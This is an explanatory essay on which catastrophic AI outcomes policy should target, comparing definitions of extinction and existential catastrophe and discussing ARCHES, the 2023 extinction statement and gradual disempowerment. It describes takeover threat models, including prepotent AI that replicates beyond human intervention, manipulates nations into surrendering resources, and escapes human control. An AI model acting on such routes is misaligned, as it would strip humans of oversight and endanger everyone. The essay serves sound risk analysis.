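# Choosing which catastrophic AI outcomes policy should aim to prevent, from human extinction to lesser disasters

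## What a worst-case target is

In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, a worst-case target is an extreme outcome that policymakers explicitly aim to prevent and use to rank their other priorities. The clearest candidate is an event in which AI causes the death of every human, quickly and against their will. People who disagree about jobs, privacy and the balance of power between states can presumably agree that this should not happen. Some researchers therefore propose organizing work on AI around preventing it. Others think it is the wrong event to choose, or doubt that policy should start from extreme events at all.

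The event in this plain case is sudden. If everyone dies within days or weeks, nobody has time to adjust, so one common argument from optimists about AI does not apply. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, in the L.A. Times, reports their argument that nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug did not end in disaster because people, governments and companies adjusted and fixed problems as they emerged. Optimists can still deny that such a sudden event is possible.

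Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, define "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. They apologize in case the omission is a moral failing.

The deaths in the plain case are also involuntary. A species could end by choice, if people everywhere decided to have no children, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be wrong. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe a related case, in which AI systems would lead humanity to extinction along a path where people could have stopped at any point but never did. They do not pursue that case, and they advise readers who care about the distinction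 to take "human extinction", in places, as shorthand for "involuntary human extinction".

Consenting to a risk of death is different from choosing to die. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström concedes that medicine's rule of informed consent does not carry over easily, because giving each person a veto would block any project that affects many people. He calls for a democratic decision instead. But people who voted to run the risk would still not have chosen to die, and those who voted against it would not have chosen even the risk.

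Both qualifications make the target easier to agree on by narrowing it. The first story in Critch and Tsimerman's catalog fits neither of them well. In it, robots become common helpers from 2027, win legal rights in more and more places, join the workforce in 2030 and soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace crops because they earn more. Humans protest, but by then they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming. Willing buyers or voters support each of the early steps, and people have years to change course. A target limited to sudden, unchosen death would exclude this story, or at least leave people arguing about whether it counts.

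### Outcome, cause, probability and policy

Debates about AI and extinction often conflate the outcome (everyone dies), the cause (such as a war or an AI system that nobody can stop), the probability, and the policy that would prevent it. People can agree on the outcome and disagree on the other three. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors agree that unchecked AI development could end in the marginalization or extinction of humanity, but report that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

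Even the outcome needs to be defined precisely. *Varieties of Doom*, a post on an online forum, argues that the popular word "doom" covers several outcomes, some milder than death and some worse, and so makes people seem to agree more than they do. One person may use it to mean a permanent dictatorship, and another to mean human extinction.

Human extinction is the death of every human being. It is premature if it happens long before natural limits would have ended the species. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does severe damage worldwide but that humanity can recover from. An existential catastrophe is an event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, whether or not anyone dies. Existential risk is the chance of such an event.

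Definitions of existential risk differ, and the difference matters for policy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, include any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as a permanent dystopia. The US Code defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who assessed such dangers for the US government, follow the legal definition and classify events that badly harm or set back civilization as global catastrophic risks. A stable worldwide tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not under the US Code.

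Causes are more varied than outcomes. Critch and Tsimerman sort every possible omnicide, the killing of all humans, into five classes. It is either unintentional or intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or AI itself. These classes cover every case, so human survival depends on blocking all five. Hendrycks and colleagues instead divide the causes of AI catastrophe by mechanism into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs that people cannot control.

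To get from a cause to an outcome, analysts write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given cause could lead to a given harm. Critch and Tsimerman's story about states can serve as one:

1. Automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from war.
2. Militaries hand the command of huge drone fleets to AI systems.
3. Leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" into the drones' instructions, so that a violation triggers an attack automatically.
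4. One response crosses another country's line, which triggers a larger response, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home.
5. The fighting spreads into a global war that kills almost everyone.

The machines in this story don't need aims of their own. In another story, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and tries to bargain using a vaccine it has kept for its staff. The bargaining fails and most humans die. The two stories have nearly the same outcome, but a treaty against automated retaliation would help with the drones but not the pathogen, so people who share a target can still need quite different policies.

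Loss of control is the cause easiest to confuse with an outcome. It means that people can no longer stop or correct what AI systems do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The paper adds that even this would not always lead to extinction, since people might live on in a dystopia or at the margins of a world they no longer run.

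An AI system does not have to seize control for humans to lose it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people passively give control away as well as cases where AI systems actively undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if AI caused enough disruption, humans could lose control without any AI gaining it. A catastrophe could also happen without any loss of control over AI, for example if a terrorist used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

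Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast less than a 5% chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050. Extinction would also kill a billion people, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider it more likely than that. Hubinger thus gives a much larger disaster more than twice the probability, in less than half the time. Forecasters who disagree this much about how likely an event is can still agree about how bad it would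 be.

People can easily agree that an outcome is bad, but a policy to prevent it requires someone to give something up. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown of AI development. According to the L.A. Times, less worried industry leaders oppose guardrails they consider unnecessary, because they want the United States to control the most powerful models.

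The fear of extinction can count in favor of building AI. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from its other dangers. Häggström thinks the present risk is well into double digits and unacceptable. Critch and Tsimerman don't propose a policy. They note that any means of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, and they leave it to politics to decide who should.

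### A target and a general aim

Most AI policy has a general aim, such as "safe AI" or "beneficial AI". A target outcome is a specific event to prevent, so anyone who proposes a measure has to explain how it would make that event less likely. The target also sets priorities: when money or political attention runs short, the measures that do most to prevent it come first.

The vagueness of "safety" was once useful. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (jbkjr, 2020) quotes an interview in which Andrew Critch recalled that researchers worried about extinction began using "AI safety" as a euphemism around 2015 and 2016, when bad outcomes were hard to discuss openly. By 2020 he thought the habit had become a real problem.

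A self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians is safer AI, but the improvement may have no bearing on extinction. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that some solutions to everyday safety problems will carry over to much more powerful systems, but they warn that others will not and could give people a false sense of security. Aiming for "beneficial AI" has a different weakness, because people would first have to settle what benefits humanity, and their preferences are unclear, changeable and often opposed.

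A worst-case target does not determine how much to spend, how much risk to accept, or which threat models to believe, so two governments could adopt the same target and regulate in opposite ways.

### Four positions

One position is that policy should target human extinction itself, as Critch and Krueger did for technical research, because it is concrete and people readily agree that it matters. A second position widens the target to every outcome about as bad, including permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose the ability to shape their own future. Lawmakers and companies often use a harm threshold instead, a number of deaths or amount of damage above which they treat an event as catastrophic. A fourth position is that extreme outcomes should not set priorities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give one argument for this in *AI existential risk probabilities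 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of extinction risk don't come from a validated method, so governments cannot use them to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who would bear the burden.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people really agree on extinction. Nearly everyone condemns killing all of humanity, but for different reasons, and some people can name outcomes they would consider worse. People also disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, including those who live far from any city or network. Anyone who thinks it could must then choose a decision rule. Expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which is a problem when nobody trusts the probabilities. Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

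The last dispute is practical. Forecasters normally learn by setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right, but Harford points out that this does not work for human extinction. Smaller losses of life or money do happen, and people can count them, which is one attraction of harm thresholds. Defenders of an extreme target must instead find precursors, meaning observable events or capabilities that would have to come before the catastrophe.

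These disputes became more urgent in the second half of 2026. In September, Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that arguments over doomsday scenarios had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. In November, the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic put the risk to humanity at 50% by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Bernie Sanders has introduced a US Senate bill that would ban developing superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

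## The case for making human extinction the target

In their 2020 report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger surveyed technical research that might help humanity survive AI. Although they found global catastrophes in general morally compelling, they considered the subject very speculative, and focused on human extinction for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They argued that computer scientists have more focused discussions when they all have the same definite outcome in mind and consider it important.

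Extinction is concrete because after a disaster, either some people are alive or nobody is. To call a disaster a global catastrophe, someone would first have to decide how many deaths are enough and how long recovery may take, a digression Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid.

A definite end point also lets researchers reason backward. Critch and Krueger sort every way fatal AI could come into use into five cases. In the first, no single team is mainly responsible. In the other four, one team is. That team may not notice that the technology will be unstoppable, or it may notice this but not see that humans could not survive the result. It may know both, but the technology gets out without its permission. Or it may release the technology knowingly. The first case is easy to overlook. For example, one group could deploy a system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks some key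 ability. If another group then published an open-source algorithm, the system could learn of it and gain the missing ability. Neither group would have built the dangerous combination or had reason to test it.

Even human extinction is hard to define in some cases. Writers such as Moravec and Hanson have imagined futures in which digital copies of human minds replace people or do most of their work. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only the copies were left, because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to present research.

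People can agree on preventing extinction without agreeing on what a good future is. A nationalist and a believer in world government want very different futures, but both futures include people. Critch and Krueger point out that an AI system that benefited all of humanity would, on most definitions of "benefit", have to leave humanity able to avoid extinction. Survival is therefore part of nearly every larger goal, though some moral views may not condemn extinction in itself.

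They had a practical reason to want a goal that many people share. Once one person can hand important tasks to one powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of the control, its creators may quarrel over how to use it, and rivals will copy it. People and institutions with very different politics would then be involved in oversight, and they would make little progress toward a goal that only some of them accepted.

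Markets are unlikely to protect humanity from extinction, so survival may need deliberate policy. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because a person who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit in return. They also give a rough argument for looking at human activity before natural hazards. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1/(100 + 2), or about 1%, that it will do so in the next century. They call this use of the rule naive and treat the result as an upper limit.

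ARCHES chose preventing human extinction as a focus for technical research. It does not claim that extinction from AI is likely, or that preventing it should override other goals.

### From transformative AI to unsurvivable AI

ARCHES narrows its definitions in three steps. The widest category is transformative AI, a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers AI that would change the world roughly as much as humans have so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People might still be able to stop or reverse those changes.

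Critch and Krueger call transformative AI "prepotent" if no group of humans could halt or reverse the change it brings, even if all of them suddenly agreed to try. A technology is therefore not prepotent if people could stop it but don't because they cannot agree. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

An AI system would not need to be smarter than humans at everything to pass this test. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough:

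- **Technological autonomy:** the system does new science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined.
- **Replication speed:** it copies itself and uses up physical resources before people can intervene, much as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal.
- **Social acumen:** it manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources.

A regulator who watched only for general, human-level intelligence could miss all three.

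The narrowest category is unsurvivable AI, whose deployment would create conditions that the human species cannot survive. ARCHES also calls this "misaligned prepotent AI". Researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it behaves in accordance with the values of some person or group. It is hard to define alignment with humanity as a whole, or to say how far a system must depart from humanity's values before it counts as misaligned. Critch and Krueger avoid the problem by calling a prepotent system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its deployment.

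Extinction is a clear threshold, but using it treats some terrible futures as acceptable. A prepotent system that kept a small human population alive in permanent captivity would not be misaligned in this sense. Critch and Krueger note that work less focused on survival might use a different threshold. Their objections to powerful AI also go beyond misalignment as they define it. They call developing any of the three abilities a "highly objectionable risk" because humanity could lose control of the future.

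If one AI system builds a second, and the second makes the Earth unlivable, Critch and Krueger's definition also leaves open whether the first system "brought about" the result. A safety claim about the first system would depend on the answer.

Systems can also move from one category to the next while in use. Developers might release a transformative system that people can still switch off, and it might later become unstoppable. People could perhaps still influence what it does to the world, but if it then became unsurvivable, they could no longer prevent extinction. A test before release would not be enough to protect against this.

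### Why large changes would be deadly

Willing extinction, in which people could change course at any point but never do, falls between prepotent and unsurvivable AI. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that it may be very important, but they set it aside partly because they suspect that a prepotent system would be unsurvivable by default, in which case a category between the two would have little use.

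The Human Fragility Argument starts from what people need to survive, including oxygen, liquid water, complex food, the absence of many poisons, and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where humans can survive only with mechanical help. Prepotent AI would by definition change the whole Earth in a way nobody could stop, and many kinds of change, if they continued, would eventually remove something people need. Any particular route to that result is unlikely, but there are many routes. To illustrate with invented numbers, 50 independent routes with a 2% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one occurs.

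Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers select designs that do what customers want, rather than choosing at random, and customers want to stay alive. Critch and Krueger allow for this by concluding only that a prepotent system is likely to be unsurvivable if nobody tries to make it safe, and that more and better-coordinated effort would reduce the danger.

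Critch and Krueger do not try to answer how much effort would be enough. They cite Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which predicts that complex systems with tightly connected parts will eventually fail. They also cite studies of highly reliable organizations, which suggest that careful managers can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. But a prepotent system would have to stay safe indefinitely, and decades of good management are weak evidence for that. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone should take the risk when AI that people can still stop could also be highly beneficial. The fragility argument supports that caution better than it supports any particular probability of extinction.

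### The 2023 statement

Extinction soon became a target in public debate as well. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his career the subject had been taboo among AI researchers, who feared for their jobs if they raised it. In 2023 he initiated a public declaration that became the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declare, in full, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

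The statement's preamble says that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it because experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to open up discussion and to create common knowledge, which means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A researcher who worries about extinction may stay silent if everyone else seems unconcerned, and a public list of names can make it easier to speak up even if it changes nobody's view of the risk.

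Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories on the day of publication, May 30, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, had not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology had signed, but no leaders from Meta had. The organizers checked signatures by email or personal contact.

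Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that experts could unite behind it even if they disagreed about specific risks or remedies. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he thought would dilute the message. The text therefore gives no cause, probability, date or policy. Both someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who expects extinction within ten years can sign it. The head of a company racing to build more powerful AI can sign it without promising to slow down.

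In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had gone further and called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed its letter, but Roose reported that few of them came from the leading AI labs. The contrast fits the idea that people in industry will agree on an outcome more readily than on a policy that burdens them. It isn't proof, because the March letter might have drawn more signatures from the same companies if it had been circulated differently. The organizers of the May statement first approached a few prominent experts, and the text then made its way to the labs.

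### Agreement without shared reasons

One account of why a short text might be useful in politics comes from legal theory. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on a fundamental principle. Two judges might both order a factory to pay for a poisoned well, one to deter other factories and the other because the well's owner had a right to clean water. In his account, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. He saw such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people with different views to show each other respect.

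Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a division between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the dangers of much more advanced AI. Division may have reduced nanotechnology researchers' political influence in the early 2000s, after a public quarrel turned into a caricature of their field. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defenses during the Cold War maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

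Stix and Maas recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when a disagreement looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. For example, people could keep arguing about advanced AI and still support the same rules against tools that let governments or companies secretly shape what people believe. Some would want the rules to protect citizens from manipulation now, and others would want them to prevent lock-in, in which one group's values become so stable that they can hardly be changed.

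The extinction target borrows from this idea but changes what people agree on. In the example from Stix and Maas, people support the same policy for different reasons. The signatories of the 2023 statement agree on an outcome to avoid, but may want different policies. A coalition that agrees on a policy can pass a law without mentioning extinction, while one that agrees only on the outcome still has to negotiate the law.

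Broad wording can still be useful. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". Abstract phrases help people adopt a constitution while they still disagree about what it requires, and courts can then decide case by case what the words mean. No comparable body has authority to decide what making extinction "a global priority" requires, so each signatory can keep their own interpretation.

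Stix and Maas warn in their own proposal that a carelessly drafted agreement may produce only vague principles, which discourage open debate about the underlying disagreements and still lead to no action. They advise tying agreements to concrete policies. They also regard agreements as stopgaps, which can break down when a new question exposes the differences people had put aside.

### What a narrow target leaves out

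The weak point in the case for targeting extinction is that people may agree to a narrow target because it leaves out whatever they dispute. Two days after the 2023 statement appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it even though he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read it as comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he saw as risks to take seriously but not panic over. He concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

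Sunstein's theory does not cover this case, because the judges in the well example reach one decision for different reasons, while Schneier and the organizers endorsed the same words but understood them as different claims. Schneier is only one signatory, and the list doesn't show how many others read the statement as he did. But his account does show that a signature is poor evidence that the signer thinks extinction is possible, let alone that it should set priorities.

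People also disagree about whether extinction from AI is urgent enough to be a priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. When they wrote, a pandemic was still under way and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. On that view, someone can accept that extinction would be terrible and still put other problems first. Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligent AI might be about five years away if nothing changed, which makes the problem urgent for anyone who accepts his estimate.

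Agreement also weakens once someone proposes a specific policy. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, cites the 2023 statement at the start of his argument for a worldwide ban on training AI systems above a fixed amount of computing. He suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, which he describes as roughly the size of ChatGPT. One international institution could exceed the limit, and it would run the world's only project to build AI with general human abilities. Miotti rejects voluntary "responsible scaling" policies, under which companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide how to respond. He objects that these policies treat AI as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, and that they let companies choose how much risk to accept. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement, was one of the organizations that proposed them.

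Supporters of the extinction target can reply that the statement was never meant to choose between such proposals. Its purpose was to make a taboo subject discussable, and saying very little helped. Detailed policies could come later, as in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. This is a good defense of the statement as a first step, but it gives less support to anyone who cites the signatures as backing for a particular law. Krueger, who initiated the statement, now wants governments to slow or pause AI development internationally and, if necessary, get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The signatories did not agree to any of these policies by signing.

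## The case for a wider target: existential catastrophe

Many researchers think extinction is too narrow a target, because people could survive in permanent captivity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples of disasters that might be about as bad as extinction even though people would survive. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization might never return. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the world permanently. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

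These disasters are comparable to extinction because the future could be very long. If humanity could last for millions of years, most of the people who could ever live are still to come, and a disaster that makes most of those lives miserable might be about as bad as one that prevents them.

Four invented scenarios show where the definitions disagree:

- Extinction: AI kills everyone and then breaks down, so no intelligent life remains.
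- Recovery: an AI-driven war kills 90% of people, and the survivors rebuild within a few centuries.
- Dictatorship: a regime uses AI to take over the world and makes most lives miserable. At first, rebels have a 1% chance of overthrowing it, but they fail and it lasts as long as humanity does.
- Succession: humans die out, and AI systems that are intelligent and can feel take their place and flourish.

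### From species to potential

Greaves first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. She objects that this definition does not require the extinction to be premature. She also argues that the species itself is not what matters, because it would not in itself be a loss if humans slowly evolved into a different species.

In her account, humans are special because they have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals and because they are intelligent. Their intelligence has let them develop technology and raise living standards, and may one day let them settle other planets. A successor with both properties, including an AI, could carry on what is valuable. It would not have to live on Earth, but an unrelated alien civilization would not make up for the loss of ours. Her best extinction-based definition of existential catastrophe is therefore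 the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Of the four scenarios, only extinction meets this definition.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use a story in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* to show why they want a definition wider than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. If an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants, the eruption was the catastrophe. But the regime had done most of the damage long before, and once it was in place, something was bound to finish humanity off sooner or later.

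The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a definition that counts the takeover. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom distinguishes four kinds:

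- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, humans live on but never reach "posthumanity", a far more advanced stage of development.
- In a shriek, they reach it, but only in a very narrow form, perhaps because a repressive world government wants it that way.
- In a whimper, an advanced civilization slowly and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value.

Bostrom's requirement that the harm be permanent excludes some horrors. He classifies a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable because humanity could recover, though he adds that it would be extremely horrible. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay, points out that genocide does not count as an existential risk in this scheme either, because it destroys one people and not all of humanity. The recovery scenario would not count, even though more than seven billion people would die in it.

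In 2013 Bostrom revised the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" allows for humanity's inevitable end, and "desirable" makes explicit that someone has to decide which developments are desirable.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that the destruction need not be complete, since some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery may remain. He leaves the threshold vague, but says that very little of the potential can be left.

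Ord's definition also covers outcomes that nobody would recognize as disasters. If humanity permanently gave up further technological progress, life might go on as it does today. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time but loses most of what adult life could have offered. He also describes "desired dystopias", such as a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

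### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the "loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world. They prefer this to defining it as a permanent loss of potential, which has trouble with catastrophes that humanity might escape. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It would be strange not to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if humanity did escape, its potential would not have been permanently lost. Under the expected-value definition, the takeover is one existential catastrophe, and if the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is a second.

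Greaves asks whether to judge the loss before or after the event. If we judge it afterwards, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it actually destroys most of the future's value, so people living under a new dictatorship could not be sure that one had happened. This approach also gives odd results. Helping a stranger across the road can change when they have children, and so which children they have. If one of their descendants became a permanent world dictator, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe.

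Greaves prefers to judge the loss by the evidence available beforehand. The choice matters less for planning than it seems to, because on either approach, if a type of takeover would probably ruin the future, making it less likely reduces existential risk.

Her definition can be written as a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

V is the value of humanity's future, and E(V) is its expected value on present evidence. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value that event C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

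To apply this to the dictatorship, suppose (using invented numbers) that the future is worth 100 units before the takeover and would be worth 0 after extinction. If the regime lasts, the future is worth 5. There is a 1% chance that rebels overthrow it, which would make the future worth 100 again. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover has destroyed about 94 of the 100 units, so it is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%.

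The result depends on how bad life under the regime is. If that future were worth 30 units instead of 5, the loss would be about 69 units, which passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. Two people could agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

Judging beforehand also affects whether the war that kills 90% of people counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that rebuilding would lead to a future worth 95, and that failing to rebuild would lead to one worth 10. If survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding, the war lowers expected value by about 9 units and does not count. If they have only a 40% chance, it lowers expected value by 56 units and counts at the lower threshold, even if they later rebuild. Rebuilding would then be a large gain in expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential "eucatastrophe".

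Greaves takes "if C" to refer to what C would cause, not what people would learn from it. Suppose AI has made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. If the public later found out, the news would be terrible. Without Greaves's distinction, that discovery would count as the catastrophe, even though the takeover had already done the damage.

Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. In one deliberately unrealistic case, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The total suffering might be as bad as extinction, but Greaves wants "existential catastrophe" to focus on the realistic cases, in which the whole future gets worse. Her preferred definition is therefore the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She argues that "potential", properly understood,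 means the same as expected value.

The table applies each definition to the four scenarios.

| Definition | Extinction | Recovery | Dictatorship | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of every human | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, simple version: end of our descendants | Yes | No | No | Depends on whether AIs are descendants |
| Greaves, extinction version: premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Yes | No | No | No |
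| Bostrom, 2002: end of intelligent life, or permanent and drastic loss of its potential | Yes | No | Yes, but unclear while escape is possible | No |
| Bostrom, 2013: adds "premature" and "desirable" | Yes | No | Yes, but unclear while escape is possible | No, if their development is desirable |
| Ord, 2020: destruction of long-term potential | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, preferred version: loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes | Only if recovery was unlikely | Yes | No, if their lives are as valuable |
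| Greaves, judged after the event | Yes | No | Yes | No, if their lives are as valuable |
| Greaves, preferred version | Yes | Only if recovery looked unlikely | Yes | No, if their lives are as valuable |

The last column shows that the "wider" target is also narrower in one respect. It adds the dictatorship, but it may leave out the death of every human if worthy successors take over. Definitions based on value might exclude this outcome even if the successors killed everyone, because those definitions depend mostly on how good the long future is, and the killing itself counts for little. Many people who want to prevent extinction would presumably object to that.

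Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilization of its own. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must therefore believe that the AI's civilization would be worse than a human one, not just that some civilization is better than none.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could also lose their future without any sudden event. Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system tried to seize power.

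They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer earns wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labor has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, who could then buy less, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

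Several pressures push companies in this direction. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster rival that does not. AI systems can be copied and work without rest, while companies that employ people must pay minimum wages and follow safety rules. If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer people able to do it.

States, including dictatorships, also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials. Soldiers might refuse an order, and officials can use discretion. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live off oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and used AI for its police and army would depend on its citizens even less.

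Even a well-functioning government might not be able to protect people from a harmful economy. It could, for instance, tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Solving the economic problem this way would make the political one worse. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

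Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today, but their share of wealth and influence keeps shrinking. In the absolute case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many can no longer afford what they need to live, which could end in extinction.

The authors consider even a comfortable version of relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it had chosen. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might disagree. The formula is compatible with both views because it doesn't specify how much of the future's value comes from humans being in charge.

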